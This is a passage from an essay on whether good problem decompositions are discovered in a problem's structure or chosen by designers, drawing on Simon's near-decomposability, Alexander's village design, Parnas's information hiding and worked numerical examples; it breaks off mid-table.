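# Are Good Problem Decompositions Discovered or Chosen?

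## What a decomposition is and what makes one good

Problem decomposition is dividing a large problem into smaller ones, solving those more or less separately, and combining the results. An architect's office does this when one person draws the foundations and another the wiring. Programmers write software in modules, mathematicians break theorems into lemmas, companies set up departments, and some AI systems now split a task and work on the pieces one by one. Each has to decide where to divide the problem, and some divisions work far better than others.

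Writers disagree about where good cuts come from. Some hold that the problem itself fixes them, so a solver has to find them. Others hold that designers make them by deciding what to keep apart and what to standardise. A team that expects to find the cuts will study a problem for a long time before dividing it, while a team that expects to make them will agree on a workable division, write down its rules and start.

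### Six decisions

A *decomposition*, sometimes called a "factorisation", is a division of a problem into *subproblems*, together with a rule for combining their solutions. The definition includes the combining rule because how much work it takes to solve the problem this way depends on that rule.

Take six yes-or-no decisions, a to f, and a score to make as large as possible:

F(a,b,c) + G(d,e,f) + H(c,d)

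F, G and H are tables of numbers. For example, a, b and c could be choices about a kitchen, and d, e and f choices about a bathroom. Choices c and d determine whether each room's plumbing goes on the wall between them, and H is what the owner saves on pipes. Trying every combination takes 2⁶ = 64 evaluations.

The formula permits a shorter route. The kitchen planner fills in the eight entries of F and keeps two numbers, the best F attainable with c = yes and the best with c = no. The bathroom planner fills in the eight entries of G and keeps the best for each value of d. Somebody then tries the four combinations of c and d, each time adding H to the two best scores that go with them. That makes 8 + 8 + 4 = 20 table entries, and the answer is still the best one, because

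max (F + G + H) = max over c, d of [ max over a, b of F(a,b,c) + max over e, f of G(d,e,f) + H(c,d) ].

The step is sound because a and b occur only in F, and e and f only in G. Once c and d are fixed, none of the kitchen planner's remaining choices can affect the bathroom. With twenty decisions in each room, and still only one in each involving the wall, the full search covers about a trillion combinations. The divided search needs only about two million entries, because the numbers of options for the two rooms are added instead of multiplied.

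The method is an old one. Guestrin and colleagues, in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (2011), a paper on planning in systems with very many possible states, apply it to four yes-or-no variables and put the saving at 63 arithmetic operations against 23. (Adding up the steps they list gives 31 rather than 23, which is still half.) They also draw the problem as a network, with a line between two variables whenever both appear in the same table. For the two rooms the drawing looks like this:

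```
a         e
| \     / |
|  c---d  |
| /     \ |
b         f
```

There are seven lines, or dependencies. The division into {a,b,c} and {d,e,f} cuts one of them, c–d. The division into {a,d,e} and {b,c,f} cuts five: a–b, a–c, c–d, d–f and e–f. Every two-group division except the first breaks up a triangle, and so cuts at least two lines.

A split that cuts five lines takes a lot of computation. The combining rule above requires a best score from each group for every setting of its decisions that have a line across the cut. With {a,d,e} and {b,c,f}, all six decisions have such a line, so no decision can be settled within its group and the last step goes through all 64 combinations again. A cleverer rule needs 32 entries, which is half the full search but still well above 20. It fixes a, d and f first, finds the best e for each setting of d and f (8 entries) and the best b and c for each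 setting of a and d (16), and then compares the settings of a, d and f (8).

### Interfaces, coupling and the dependency matrix

The *interface* between two parts is everything that those working on one must know about the other. For the two rooms, it consists of c, d and the table H. *Coupling* is how strongly the right choice in one part depends on choices in another. If H had the same number in all four cells, there would be no coupling, and each planner could pick the best room without considering the other. If the largest and smallest entries of H differ by w, planners who ignore each other lose at most w compared with the best total, because each still gets the best possible F or G and only H can fall short. A line in the drawing shows that a dependency exists, but not how much can be lost by ignoring it.

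*Notes on Decomposition Methods* (Boyd, Xiao and colleagues, 2008) gives the general form. Two subproblems each have private variables and share a variable y, called the complicating or interface variable. Once y is fixed, the subproblems can be solved separately, and choosing a good y is the master problem. The notes describe two ways of solving it. In the first, a coordinator sets y directly and adjusts it based on the results from each subproblem. In the second, each subproblem has its own copy of y and is solved for the best value of that copy, given a price on the shared quantity. The coordinator adjusts the price until the copies agree. Both methods divide the problem in the same way, but the first combines the solutions as a planning office would and the second as a market would.

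Coupling between parts is seldom zero, and often it doesn't need to be. Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, called systems *near-decomposable* if their parts interact much more strongly inside themselves than with each other. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon 1962) illustrates this with a building that has perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. If temperatures vary throughout the building at first, then after several hours the cubicles in any one room have nearly the same temperature, though the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has evened out. In the short run each room behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run the others affect it only through their average temperatures. One thermometer per room is then enough, so the interface between two rooms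 is a single reading on each side.

Engineers record such patterns in a *dependency matrix*, which they usually call a design structure matrix or DSM. *Design and Structure Matrix (DSM)*, a page on the website of the method's users, credits Don Steward with the first published version, in 1981. Each element gets a row and a column, and a mark shows a dependency. For the six decisions:

| | a | b | c | d | e | f |
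|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | | × | × | | | |
| **b** | × | | × | | | |
| **c** | × | × | | × | | |
| **d** | | | × | | × | × |
| **e** | | | | × | | × |
| **f** | | | | × | × | |

Twelve of the fourteen marks lie in two square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, and the two outside both record the dependency between c and d. Listing the decisions in the order a, d, e, b, c, f, with blocks for {a,d,e} and {b,c,f}, puts ten of the same fourteen marks outside the blocks. Reordering doesn't change the dependencies, but it can make a good division easier or harder to see.

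This matrix is symmetrical because the best c depends on d and the best d depends on c. Many matrices also show the direction of each dependency. *Reading a DSM* explains a convention in which a row shows what an element supplies to others and a column shows what it receives. Its six-element example contains a pair in sequence (element 1 feeds element 2), a pair with no link (3 and 4) and a pair that feed each other (5 and 6). When work is divided, a sequence needs one handover, whereas two mutually dependent elements need either several rounds of revision or one person to decide both. Numbers in place of marks can show how strong each dependency is.

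### What "good" can mean

The two rooms show a saving in search, which is the benefit that mathematicians and computer scientists usually have in mind. But coordinating the subproblems also takes work, which can cancel the saving. Boyd points out in his lecture slides *Decomposition Methods* that dividing a problem helps only if the subproblems are sufficiently easier than the whole and the master problem converges fast enough.

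How long a search takes also depends on whether the solver can tell that a part is right. Simon imagines a safe with ten dials of a hundred settings each. A blind search has to try, on average, half of 100¹⁰ combinations, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 10 × 50 = 500 trials. The correct setting of each dial is independent of the others in both safes, but dividing the problem into ten dials doesn't shorten the search unless the burglar can check each dial separately.

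Easier checking is therefore a merit of its own. In the two-room example, an auditor who suspects the kitchen planner can check F without opening G. The price method of Boyd and colleagues allows a stronger check. Their problems ask for the lowest cost, and at every step the prices give a lower bound on it. Averaging the two sides' copies of y usually gives a workable plan, whose cost is an upper bound. The solver can use the gap between the bounds to limit how far the plan could be from the best one, even while the best one is unknown.

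A manager may care more about communication. The two planners each pass on two numbers and receive one decision, and they never need to meet. An engineer who has to maintain a system for twenty years will care about change. If the price of bathroom tiles goes up, G needs new entries and the last four sums need redoing, but the table for the kitchen stays the same. Browning, in *The Design Structure Matrix*, lists robustness and modification with minimal disruption among the benefits of modular systems.

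These merits do not always come together. Suppose the owner announces at the start that the kitchen plumbing goes on the shared wall, so that c = yes. The kitchen planner now has four combinations to try and the bathroom planner eight, for a total of twelve entries instead of twenty. After the announcement, the planners don't need to exchange anything, and a change to the bathroom cannot disturb the kitchen. But if the best plan has c = no, they will never find it, and if the owner later reverses the announcement, both have to go back to work. Fixing c makes search, communication and most changes easier, but it can worsen the plan and makes changing c itself harder. Boyd and colleagues report that a decentralised method can be slower than a centralised one, in some cases much slower, but that engineers may still prefer it because it lets separate subsystems coordinate through a simple protocol.

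So the best division for a single computer looking for the optimum once may not be the best for two firms that will revise the product every year. That doesn't necessarily make the choice a matter of taste, because once we have a measure of how good a division is, we can calculate which one is best.

### Four claims inside "discovered"

The *domain structure* of a problem is the pattern of what depends on what in the thing the problem is about. When people say that good decompositions are discovered, they may be making any of four claims about it:

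1. *Inequality*: the domain makes some decompositions much worse than others.
2. *Uniqueness*: one decomposition is best.
3. *Independence*: which one is best does not depend on who solves the problem or why.
4. *Foresight*: a solver can find it before most of the work is done.

Inequality is easy to establish, at least case by case. In the example of the two rooms, counting table entries is enough. But writers often infer the other claims from it. *My decomposition of the alignment problem*, a forum post on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, states that which options can vary independently is a feature of the problem, and concludes that solvers do not get to choose the factorisation. The premise is right and supports inequality, but it leaves open whether several divisions might respect the same dependencies equally well, and whether different solvers should prefer different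 ones.

The example of the two rooms already casts doubt on uniqueness. No other division into two cuts as few lines as {a,b,c} and {d,e,f}. But the same 20-entry calculation also describes a division into three, with {a,b} for a kitchen fitter, {e,f} for a bathroom fitter and {c,d} for a plumber. That division cuts four lines and takes exactly as much search. An office with a plumber on the staff might well prefer it, which gives some reason to doubt independence too.

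Simon thought it "somewhat arbitrary" where one stops dividing a system, although his essay is often read as a defense of natural divisions. For some purposes an astronomer can treat whole stars or galaxies as elementary, and one biologist takes the cell as the basic unit where another takes a protein molecule or an amino acid residue. This allows a modest form of independence, in which our purpose determines the level and nature determines the divisions at that level. Simon also raised a harder possibility, that the world looks hierarchical to people because they cannot understand whatever is not hierarchical. He declined to decide between the two explanations, though he believed that the world's really being hierarchical was at least half the truth. *Building and Creating a DSM* tells users of dependency matrices to define the system's boundary first, since a different boundary produces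 a different matrix, so they make a choice before there is any structure to discover.

Foresight is the claim that matters most to anyone with a deadline, and the example makes it look easier than it is because the formula shows the dependencies. A solver who can only submit combinations and see their total scores would have to try all 64 to be certain that a and d do not interact, since an interaction could show up in a single combination. By then, the solver would already have found the best answer. In practice, people rely on prior knowledge or settle for less than certainty.

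Even a complete drawing of the dependencies does not show the best way to use it. The method of the two rooms can deal with variables in any order, but the order affects how much work it takes. For one small network in Rina Dechter's *Bucket Elimination* (2013), the largest intermediate table covers two variables in one order and three in the reverse order, and the work grows exponentially with that number. Guestrin and colleagues note that finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case, and that some networks have no good order. They add that rules of thumb have worked on a large variety of practical problems. This favours a weaker kind of foresight, in which a solver can often find a good decomposition early without being able to prove it is the best.

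All sides in the dispute accept inequality, so examples of bad decompositions, however vivid, don't favour any of them. The *domain-fixed view* is that the problem's structure determines which decompositions are good, so solvers must discover them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, turned this into a slogan in *The Plan* (2023), "You Don't Get To Choose The Problem Factorization". In its strongest form, the view includes uniqueness and independence as well as inequality. Its holders are more guarded about foresight. In response to the complaint that nobody can see beforehand how to split a task, Wentworth agrees that it takes work but insists that the way to do it is to look at the problem.

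The *design-choice view* is that designers create a decomposition by deciding what to hide, standardise or separate. Its holders reject uniqueness and independence but accept inequality. David Parnas, the software engineer whose work they cite most often, argued in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) that the effectiveness of a division depends on the criteria used to make it. They seldom treat foresight as a claim about discovery, since a designer can choose a division on the first day without having found anything.

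According to the *solver-relative view*, the best decomposition depends on the domain and on the solver's limits and purpose. Someone who holds this view accepts inequality, rejects independence, and can accept uniqueness only for a given solver and purpose. Foresight remains open, and the answer may differ between solvers.

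## The case that the domain fixes the good decompositions

Wentworth's slogan came out of an argument about how to organise people. *The Plan* retells that argument in a version he calls overcompressed and modified. One speaker says a large group can do big things only by dividing the problem along narrow interfaces. One team can then make a big pile of rocks while another tests widgets, and they need to confer only about things like building space. The other speaker replies that this sounds great if somebody already knows how to divide the problem that way. In practice the first attempt fails, managers press everyone to act as if the interfaces were real, and nobody finds the solutions that cut across teams. The second speaker imagines a widget tester who wants to pay someone to take away all the rocks, and to buy a giant resonator that will keep the whole building shaking. The manager sees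 that neither plan affects office space and approves both without asking the team piling up the rocks.

Wentworth thinks both speakers have a point. Large projects need narrow interfaces, but invented ones fail because the problem determines where the narrow places are, and people have to find them. One team's rock collecting was part of the interface between the two teams, even though someone had written down only office space.

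This is hard to dispute, but the firm could also rent the rock team a yard across town, where the resonator would no longer bother them. Wentworth could answer that the firm would then have changed the problem rather than divided the old one differently. Much of the disagreement between him and proponents of the design-choice view is about how often designers are free to change the problem.

His earlier post *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* takes its first example from the design writer Don Norman. Norman had a refrigerator with two compartments and a labelled control for each, but he couldn't get the temperatures right. The machine had only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control adjusted the thermostat, and the other adjusted the proportion of cold air going to each compartment. Suppose the machine makes 100 units of cold air and sends 60 to the freezer and 40 to the fresh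 food. To give the freezer 70 while the fresh food keeps its 40, the owner has to raise the total to 110 and the freezer's share from 60% to about 64%. Changing one compartment's temperature without affecting the other takes both controls, so an owner who trusts the labels will keep upsetting one compartment while correcting the other.

Wentworth's point is that the labels divide the problem in a way the machinery does not. But the manufacturer chose the structure that the owner has to discover. As the post notes, using a single thermostat makes the fridge cheap. A more expensive fridge with two thermostats and two cooling units would make the labels correct, and so would a chip that takes the two temperatures the owner wants and works out the total and the share.

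Another example in the same post fits the domain-fixed view less well. A designer asked an engineer to add an element at the top of a web page and leave everything else where it was, and they argued about it for half an hour. The designer's tools built pages from the bottom up, so a new element at the top moved nothing else. The engineer's tools built them from the top down, so it moved everything. Wentworth concludes that someone has to translate between such structures, and that few people can. But the designer and engineer were working on the same page, and whether a change at the top affected the rest depended on the tool.

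Wentworth finds evidence on a much larger scale in the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's name for a pattern in AI's history in which general methods with more and more computing power overtook systems that had human knowledge built in. Wentworth thinks researchers mostly picked how to divide up the world without doing the work to discover its natural divisions, and they failed. Later systems, he says, found those divisions through optimisation, though not in a form that people can see. He contrasts this with the more common reading, that brute force beats clever design.

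The first half of this reading is a fair account of why hand-built categories lost, but the second half is harder to support. If nobody can see the divisions inside a trained system, it is too early to say that they are natural, or that two systems have found the same ones. A system might succeed with any of several workable decompositions. Researchers who look for the units of neural networks are trying to settle this. Until they do, the history shows that people often choose decompositions badly, which supports the claim that some are better than others but not that there is a single best one.

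### Why the world might have joints

The usual metaphor for this view comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates wants a speaker to divide a subject at its natural joints rather than hack through a part like a bad butcher. He is talking about classifying things (his example is madness, of which love is one kind), not dividing up work. A carcass has more joints than any butcher uses, so the metaphor allows several good ways of cutting. It also gives no reason to expect that a subject has joints.

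Simon supplied one, beginning with a mathematical result that he and the economist Albert Ando published in 1961. The smallest version of his insulated building is enough to show how it works. There are two rooms with two cubicles each. Heat flows between the cubicles of a room at a rate k per degree of difference, and through the wall, from each cubicle to its neighbour on the other side, at a much smaller rate ε. With temperatures x₁ and x₂ in one room and y₁ and y₂ in the other,

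dx₁/dt = k(x₂ − x₁) + ε(y₁ − x₁)

and the other three equations have the same form. Averaging the two equations for a room cancels the terms in k. If X and Y are the average temperatures of the rooms, what remains is

dX/dt = ε(Y − X)

which contains no individual cubicle at all. The gap between the rooms shrinks as e^(−2εt), and the gaps inside them shrink roughly as e^(−2kt). Let k be 1 per hour and ε be 0.01, and start the cubicles at 10 and 20 degrees in one room and 20 and 30 in the other. After three hours the cubicles in each room differ by about 0.02 degrees, while the rooms still differ by 9.4. It takes about five days for the rooms to come within one degree of each other.

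Simon and Ando proved that near-decomposable systems generally behave this way. This is one of the strongest arguments for the domain-fixed view. The pattern of heat flow determines which cubicles belong together, what a model of one room must include about the other (a single average), and for how long it can leave out even that. An analyst who grouped one cubicle from each room would separate strongly linked cubicles and get wrong answers within minutes.

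Chemistry has a similar pattern. Simon gives the energy of a typical covalent bond, the kind that holds a molecule together, as 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole. A hydrogen bond, which links one molecule to another, has about 10. Anyone who sets the threshold for a "strong" link between those figures will pick out the same water molecules. But ionic bonds generally fall in that gap, and a crystal of table salt, which they hold together, has no separate molecules. So the boundaries depend on who draws them unless there is a wide gap between strong and weak interactions.

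Wentworth adds an argument from chaos. In a box of gas, or among many billiard balls on a table, even slight uncertainty about the starting positions soon makes almost all the detail useless for prediction, and only the total energy still helps to predict the distant future. Any solver that isn't omniscient, human or machine, therefore ends up with the same short summary. This is a rare argument for independence as well as inequality, and the theory of natural latents extends it to other systems. But the argument only works for questions about the far future, and someone who wants to know where one ball will be a second from now needs a different summary.

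Simon admits that "vanishingly few" of all thinkable systems are near-decomposable, but maintains that such systems are far from rare in nature. He also mentions an exception in economics, his own field, where consumption has strong links to most other parts of an economy. Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, calls the assumption "a little optimistic". He writes that the connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict. This is a gap in the argument, because a weak link in the heat equations always has a weak effect per degree of temperature difference, whereas in a nonlinear system a small push can sometimes tip a part into another state.

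### The watchmakers

Simon uses a parable to explain why near-decomposable systems should be common. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces and he has to begin again. Hora designed his watches so that ten parts make a stable subassembly, ten of those make a larger one, and ten of the larger ones make a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

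Suppose each part goes in without interruption with probability q = 0.99, and let E(n) be the average number of placements needed to get n in a row. To reach n, a watchmaker first has to reach n − 1 and then place one more part. With probability 1 − q the phone rings and he starts over. So

E(n) = E(n − 1) + 1 + (1 − q)·E(n), which gives E(n) = (q⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − q).

Tempus needs E(1,000), or about 2.3 million, placements. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies of ten (100 small ones, ten larger ones and the watch), which takes 111 × E(10), or about 1,174, placements. Tempus therefore needs a little under 2,000 times as many placements as Hora.

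Simon's own estimate was 4,000. He multiplied the ratio of attempts by the ratio of work lost per interruption, which he put at 100 parts for Tempus against five for Hora, a factor of 20. But nine in ten of Hora's attempts succeed, and those use all ten parts. His average attempt therefore costs about 9.6 placements, so the factor should be about 10.5, which roughly halves the answer. Simon warned readers not to take the number seriously, and the correction doesn't affect his argument. The interruption rate does:

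| Chance of interruption per part | Placements, Tempus | Placements, Hora | Tempus ÷ Hora |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,316,000 | 1,174 | 1,970 |

When interruptions are rare, Tempus is faster than Hora, because Hora has 110 extra joins to make. They break even at about one interruption in 5,000 placements. The best way to build the watch thus depends on how often the telephone rings as well as on the watch itself. Hora's scheme also isn't the only good one. If groups of twenty were stable, he could make fifty of them and join them all in a final step, averaging 1,178 placements, only five more than he needs now.

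The parable shows that stable subassemblies help a great deal when interruptions are common, but not that a given problem has any. Hora's watches have them because he designed them that way, and Tempus made equally complex watches without them, so a defender of the design-choice view could use the parable too.

Simon's claim about nature is easier to defend, since nature has no designer. Complex things that can form through stable intermediate stages will appear much sooner than things that can't, so most of the complex things we find should be hierarchies. He made this conditional on the number and distribution of stable intermediate forms. Where they exist, the argument explains why cells, molecules and atoms have parts. It is less useful to a mathematician with a conjecture, which did not form through the chance assembly of smaller conjectures. Simon suggests that recognisable partial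 results play the role of subassemblies in proofs, but the mathematician does not know in advance whether a particular theorem has any.

A commenter on Wentworth's post accepts that evolved systems will be modular, but argues that how they divide into parts depends on their history. A fish's pectoral fin is a row of straight rays, moved by muscles inside the body. A dolphin's flipper does much the same job, but it is a modified foreleg with finger bones. Swimming explains why both animals have a steering surface, while ancestry explains why those surfaces are divided into different parts.

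### A village in 141 requirements

Nature's joints are of little use to a designer who has no way to find them in a design problem. In *Notes on the Synthesis of Form*, Christopher Alexander, an architect trained in mathematics, proposed a way to find them. His introduction to the book, reprinted in *The Need for Rationality* (Alexander, 1964), argues that designers who cannot find the order a problem calls for fall back on an arbitrary one. Richard Gabriel (2023), in *Dawning Insights in Early Christopher Alexander*, reconstructs Alexander's method from the book and the research reports behind it.

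The designer first lists everything that could go wrong, such as a kitchen that is hard to clean or a front door that visitors can't find. Each item is a *misfit variable*, which is 1 if the misfit is present and 0 if it isn't. A link joins two items if dealing with one can affect the other. The designer then looks for groups with many links inside them and few between them.

Alexander used a model of flickering lights to explain why such groups matter. Each light represents a requirement and is on while that requirement is unmet. Every second, a light that is on has an even chance of going off, and a light that is off has an even chance of coming back on if it is connected to one that is on. The design is finished when all the lights are off. If ten lights start on and none are connected, they are all off after about five seconds on average. If every light is connected to every other, they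 all have to go off in the same second, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 seconds on average. If the lights are split into two separate groups of five and connected only within each group, it takes about 48 seconds on average.

To compare divisions, Alexander used a formula. Let N be the number of possible pairs of requirements, L the number of links, s the number of pairs that a division separates, and c the number of links it cuts. The score is

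R = (N·c − L·s) / √(s·(N − s))

and lower is better. It is negative when the division cuts fewer links than a random one with groups of the same sizes would. For the six decisions about a kitchen and a bathroom, N is 15 and L is 7. The division by rooms gets −6.5, and the bad division into {a,d,e} and {b,c,f} gets +1.6. The division among a kitchen fitter, a bathroom fitter and a plumber gets −4.0, clearly worse than the division by rooms, although both take the same 20 table entries to search. So the links alone do not settle which division is best. Whoever writes the formula has a say in it too.

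Alexander's worked example was the redesign of an Indian village of 600 people. He had lived in such a village, and he listed 141 requirements, including good drinking water, no overcrowding, and room for men's groups to chat and smoke late at night. There were about 1,400 links between them, so the average requirement was linked to twenty others. His result has twelve minor groups within four major ones, which deal roughly with cattle and fuel, farming and irrigation, communal life, and private life.

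One of the minor groups shows what the method was for. It combines the sacredness of cattle with cattle breeding, cattle disease, dairy marketing, famine, malnutrition and the visits of a government worker. These come from at least five of the thirteen headings in Alexander's list, including religion, water and health. A planner working heading by heading would have given them to different people. Alexander saw that they needed one place, with controlled access for the animals, a disinfectant bath for their hooves, central milking, food storage and a room for the visitor. *Notes on Notes on the Synthesis of Form*, a summary of the book, says designers commonly make the mistake of grouping constraints by what is easy to explain rather than by what makes the parts independent.

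Gabriel tried to reproduce the result, but none of his versions of Alexander's programs gave exactly the published groups. The table of links contains fifty that run in one direction only, thirty of them involving the requirement to make the best use of fertile land. He then ran one program 100 times on a single major group of forty requirements and got 70 different decompositions, although Alexander had written that his methods gave "extremely stable optima". Every run scored −91.6 on the first split, slightly better than Alexander's −89.6. At the lowest level, the scores ranged from about −137 to −145, and two different decompositions tied for the best.

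This is direct evidence against uniqueness, at least for this problem as Alexander described it. The links rule out most divisions but leave a large number that are nearly as good as each other. A defender of the domain-fixed view can reply that Alexander allowed only one strength of link, and so left out the differences in strength that Simon's theorem relies on. A list that separated strong links from weak ones might have given a clearer answer. The blog post *Using networks to design an Indian village* (2021) provides the original network as a data file for anyone who wants to try other methods.

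Another objection would apply even with better data. Steadman, in a commentary that draws on his book *The Evolution of Designs* (1979), calls the procedure paradoxical. A designer needs some form in mind to imagine a misfit between it and its surroundings, but the method requires the links between requirements before there is a form. For example, the village needs water for the cattle and clean drinking water for the people. These requirements conflict if people and cattle share a well, and hardly at all if they don't, but whether to share a well is one of the things the design is meant to decide. If many links are like this, the list records the designer's assumptions along with the structure of the problem.

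In a new preface in 1971, Alexander wrote that such a complicated and formal method was quite unnecessary for finding the independent parts of a design. He still believed that there were such parts, but some years earlier he had come to doubt that they could be kept separate. In a research report on his programs, he listed among their weaknesses that the most natural subsystems often overlap.

### Overlap

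A year after the book, Alexander's *A City is Not a Tree* turned that weakness into an attack on modern town planning. A collection of units is a *tree* if any two of them are either completely separate or one inside the other. In a *semilattice*, units may overlap, but the part that two overlapping units share must also be a unit. Alexander argued that planned cities such as Brasília and Chandigarh are trees, while cities that grew over centuries are semilattices.

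His small example is a street corner in Berkeley, where a newsrack stands in the entrance of a drugstore. People waiting for the traffic light look at the headlines and sometimes buy a paper. The newsrack belongs both with the drugstore and with the traffic light and pavement. His larger example is Ruth Glass's plan to divide Middlesbrough, an English city of 200,000, into 29 neighbourhoods. When Glass checked whether the people who used a neighbourhood's schools, clubs, post office and grocers all came from the same area, she found that each service had its own territory and that the territories overlapped.

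If that is typical, no city can be partitioned cleanly, and any partition has to cut through systems that work. Alexander thought planners partition cities anyway because the mind imposes trees on things that are not trees. Asked to remember an orange, a watermelon, a football and a tennis ball, people group them as fruit and balls, or as small round things and large egg-shaped ones, but they can't picture both groupings at once. Earlier, in *Notes on the Synthesis of Form*, Alexander had considered and rejected the idea that hierarchy is an illusion of the human brain, while Simon had left that question open.

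Alexander still believed that planners had to discover the right structure rather than choose it, though he admitted that he couldn't yet draw a plan that had it. He insisted that a city needs "the right overlap" and that overlap for its own sake produces chaos ("A garbage can is full of overlap"). His essay counts against the assumption that a good decomposition must be a partition, but not against the claim that good decompositions are discovered.

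Even the narrower conclusion has critics. One objection is that Alexander counts overlaps without weighing them, although near-decomposability allows for weak links between parts. People reading headlines at a red light hardly affect how an engineer should time it, so treating the two separately introduces almost no error. The objection works less well for his other cases. He points out that people in London mostly work outside the community where they live. A planner who treats each community as self-contained ignores this commuting, which shapes the whole day of most adults and affects the tax revenue of both places.

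A second reply is to treat whatever two parts share as their interface. Once somebody decides where the newsrack stands, one person can plan the drugstore and another the crossing. Boyd and colleagues treat a shared variable this way, and it takes little work when the overlap is small. But in Middlesbrough nearly every house lies in the territory of several services, so the shared part would be most of the town, and the planner would again have to consider everything together.

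Harary and Rockey (1976), in *A city is not a semilattice either*, accept the value of analysing cities with such mathematics but reject some of Alexander's arguments and his conclusion. The definition of a semilattice is a weak foundation for a planning rule. Any collection of units becomes a semilattice if one adds all the overlaps, so a planner learns almost nothing about where to draw a boundary from knowing that a city is a semilattice.

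Wentworth argues that people who call a system hopelessly complex have picked the wrong units to describe it. Someone who describes a neural network as a decision tree will need an enormous tree, and may conclude that the network is too complicated to understand, when the problem is the choice of description. Wentworth once believed that nobody would ever understand evolved organisms, but he changed his mind after reading how much regular structure biologists had found in the networks genes use to control one another.

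This is a good reason to keep looking, but it is an awkward defence of the domain-fixed view, because every failure to find natural divisions can be put down to not looking properly. The view needs a test for when someone has found the right ones. Wentworth gives an example of what passing such a test would be like. An engineer who wants to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio might check that the signal has no correlation with the device's internal activity, but an eavesdropper can still recover the secrets from subtler statistics. If the engineer instead makes sure that the *mutual information* is zero, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the probabilities for the other, no eavesdropper can recover anything from the signal. The same measure could show whether two parts of a system are independent given their interface, but only where somebody can estimate the probabilities.

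In most projects nobody can do that at the outset. One commenter on *The Plan* argues that people working on a problem they don't understand will patch their way forward, and that the patches will gradually come to reflect the problem's structure. The commenter therefore advises them to stop every so often and divide the work again, using what they have learned. People who follow this advice choose their first division expecting to replace it.

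## The case that decompositions are design decisions

Parnas also expected people to revise their programs, but he thought they could prepare for it. If designers list the decisions they are likely to revise, they can divide the work so that each revision affects only one part of the program. He makes this argument in his 1972 article using a small program, which he estimated a good programmer could write in a week or two.

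The program produces a KWIC ("key word in context") index, which lets readers find a title by any word in it. It repeatedly moves the first word of each line to the end until every word has been first, then lists all the resulting lines alphabetically. From "Notes on Form" it makes "Form Notes on", "Notes on Form" and "on Form Notes", so a reader who remembers only the last word can look under F.

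### One program, two divisions

The usual way to divide this program is by steps. An input module reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each memory word, the machine's fixed-size unit of storage. A circular shift module makes a table of where each shifted line begins. An alphabetising module makes a sorted copy of that table, an output module prints the index, and a master control module runs the other four in turn. Parnas thought most programmers would divide it roughly like this because they were trained to start with a flowchart.

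His alternative begins with a list of design decisions that are difficult or that are likely to change. Each module hides one of these decisions from the others, which he called *information hiding*. Only the line storage module contains the details of how text is stored in memory. Other modules get characters by calling CHAR(r,w,c), which returns character c of word w in line r. The circular shifter offers similar functions for the shifted lines, and the rest of the program works the same whether it stores those lines or computes them on request. The alphabetiser returns the line that comes i-th in alphabetical order, and the other modules don't depend on when it does the sorting.

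Parnas had come to the idea through a failure at the Dutch company Philips, which he describes in a later set of slides, *Modularization by Information Hiding*. A compiler expert and a database expert had lunch, and one gave the other a data format on a napkin. Somebody copied and filed the napkin. The format later changed but the filed copy was not updated, and the two components failed to work together. At the time, Parnas could not say what the two men should have done instead. He later concluded that they should have shared a module that hid the format, and told each other only how to use it.

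Both designs of the index work. Parnas compares them on five changes that he considers likely:

| Change | Modules to alter if divided by steps | Modules to alter if divided by hidden decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Input arrives in a new format | input | input |
| Lines no longer all stay in main memory | every module | line storage |
| Characters no longer packed four to a word | every module | line storage |
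| Shifted lines stored in full, not as a table of positions | circular shift, alphabetiser, output | circular shift |
| Sorting done bit by bit, not all at once | alphabetiser, output | alphabetiser |

If the five changes are equally likely, a change requires altering about three modules on average in the step design and one in the hiding design.

No change on this list favours the step design, but it is easy to think of one that does. Suppose a library wants a page number beside every entry. In the step design, the input module stores a table of page numbers and the output module looks them up, since the existing tables already record which original line each shift came from. In the hiding design, the input module has to read the number, line storage has to keep it, the circular shifter has to pass it on, and the output module has to print it. That makes four modules instead of two. If slightly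 more than half of all changes were like this one, the step design would be easier to maintain. The hiding design would also run slower unless programmers took special care, because it keeps passing control between modules. So a designer choosing between them has to decide which changes to prepare for and how much speed to give up for them.

Parnas adds that the two designs could use the same algorithms and data formats, and that the finished programs might even be identical in the form the machine runs. This is probably the best argument for the design-choice view. If two divisions can produce the same program, we can't determine which division is better even from a complete description of that program. The divisions differ in what each programmer has to know while writing or changing it. *Encapsulation theory fundamentals* (2008) accordingly treats information hiding as something people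 practise for their own benefit, not the machine's, and points out that information hiding restricts the dependencies programmers could create later as well as those already in the code. A dependency matrix drawn from finished code doesn't include those potential dependencies.

A defender of the domain-fixed view could answer that the structure of a problem lies in how the decisions depend on each other, not in machine code. Parnas's second example, a translator for Markov algorithms, supports this answer. A Markov algorithm is an ordered list of rules for rewriting a string of characters. Running one means finding the first rule whose pattern occurs in the string, applying it at the leftmost match, and starting again from the top of the list. Programmers usually divided such a translator in one way if it was an interpreter, which carries out each rule as it reads it, and in another if it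 was a compiler, which first turns the rules into machine code. In the 1971 report behind his article, Parnas instead has separate modules for storing rules, interpreting a rule, changing the string, choosing the next rule, input and output. This division worked for both kinds of translator and for mixtures of the two, with major changes only to the module that interprets rules. But his modules follow the definition of a Markov algorithm almost word for word, so he seems to have found this division in the problem, even though he was following his own advice about hiding decisions.

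### Rules that somebody has to set

To hide a decision, designers have to give everyone else something to rely on in its place. Cai and Sullivan (2004), in *Software Design Spaces*, show how this works with two programs, A and B, where B's algorithm has to suit the way A stores its data:

| Decision | Depends on, at first | Depends on, after a shared interface |
|---|---|---|
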